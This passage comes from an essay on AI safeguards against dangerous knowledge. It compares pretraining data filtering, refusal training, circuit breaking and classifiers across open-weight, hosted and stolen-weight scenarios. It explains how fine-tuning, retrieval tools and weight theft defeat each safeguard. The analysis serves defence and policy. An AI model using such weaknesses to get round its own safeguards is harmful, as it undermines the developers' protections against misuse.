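| Cost | Under 1% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, but only before or during pretraining | A short round of training, plus examples or ratings | A short round of training | A small amount of computing on every request, plus upkeep |
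| How the developer can reverse it | Teach the missing subject | Train again | Take off the adapters | Change the rules or switch it off |
| Harm to legitimate use | Everyone loses the subject and perhaps some of its neighbours | Some refusals of harmless questions | Little effect on general tests, but the model can't use documents on the subject | About one request in 2,000 flagged, some of them harmful |
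| Resistance to fine-tuning | The best of the four, though not permanent | Poor; dozens of examples can be enough | Poor; even harmless data can undo it | None once someone else has the weights |
| Resistance to retrieval | None | Unreliable | Good until someone fine-tunes the model | Probably good, since it checks the answer whatever its source |

The entry on refusal training and retrieval is based on Yu and colleagues (2025), which O'Brien and colleagues cite as showing that models often behave less safely when they have search tools. The entry on classifiers is an inference from how classifiers work, because Cunningham and colleagues didn't test retrieval separately.

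### An open-weight release

If a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at biology, classifiers can help honest companies that use it, but anyone else can leave them out. Refusal training and circuit breaking will work until someone fine-tunes the model. Filtering the training data is the only approach in the table likely to withstand fine-tuning for long, and Siddiqui and colleagues also consider control of that data the most robust defence for open weights.

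The developer should therefore filter the most dangerous part of the subject before pretraining and add the other two treatments. They require few resources, and many users will never change the weights. While it lasts, circuit breaking also covers filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use documents in the prompt.

Filtering is harder to justify in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge and a developer can't make exceptions for defenders in an open release. The developer has to decide whether the benefits of open release outweigh the risk of leaving the knowledge in.

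The decision also depends on how well the finished model resists attack. If a modestly funded group could restore the filtered knowledge, or get similar help by giving the model a search tool, filtering hasn't made the release safe. The developer should then ask how much the model adds to what is already public. If it adds a lot, the remaining option is to keep the weights private and host the model.

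### A hosted model

The case for teaching a model the knowledge and then training it to refuse is much stronger when the model is hosted. Users can't alter the weights directly, and the provider can watch for misuse, correct its rules and vet people who need more access. Withholding a whole field of biology would deny users a lot of useful help in order to prevent misuse that the provider has other ways to catch.

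Classifiers still flag harmless requests from honest users. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are truly dangerous (a number chosen only for illustration). If the system flags 0.05% of all requests, it flags 5,000 a day. Even if it catches all 100 dangerous requests, 98% of those it flags are harmless. These errors probably mostly affect scientists, since their questions look most like dangerous ones. In tests of individual classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

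The provider could filter out a small amount of material that hardly any legitimate user needs. If an attacker got past the classifiers, the model would then have less to reveal. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that still lacks the knowledge after fine-tuning gives stronger evidence of safety than one that has only refused so far. Filtering would be more useful to a provider whose classifiers were weak or whose users were mostly anonymous.

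If the company also sells fine-tuning, it shouldn't rely on safeguards inside the weights, because a customer's harmless data could accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Fine-tuning doesn't remove classifiers that run outside the model, but it changes the activations a probe uses, so a probe may need retraining.

### A hosted model whose weights might be stolen

A stolen model is as exposed as an open-weight one, except that its developer may never have tested it for that situation.

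In simplified terms, it makes sense to withhold a domain if

p × H > B

where p is the chance that someone steals the weights while the model is still unusually capable, H is the harm that withholding would prevent if they did, and B is the benefit that legitimate users would lose. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but the formula shows what the decision depends on. H is small if a thief could cheaply teach the model the missing subject, so a filter that is easy to undo is worth little here, however likely the theft.

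H also depends on who the thief is. A government with its own weapons programme may already have the missing data and the experts to use it, so filtering would barely slow it down. Filtering would do more if the thief published the weights, because most people who downloaded them would have neither the data nor the experts. A developer worried mainly about a public leak therefore has more reason to filter than one worried mainly about a hostile state.

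Keeping a separate full version for vetted scientists can lower B. Removable modules, like those Roland and colleagues built, could do the same, but only if the company stored the sensitive modules on different servers from the rest of the model. Otherwise, a single theft would take both.

The developer has to weigh all this before pretraining, when it knows least about how capable the model will be or how well its own security will hold. If it is unsure, it can filter the subject out of the pretraining data and teach it later to a separate copy of the model. Teaching the subject first and removing it later is much riskier, because unlearning may leave some of the knowledge in the model.
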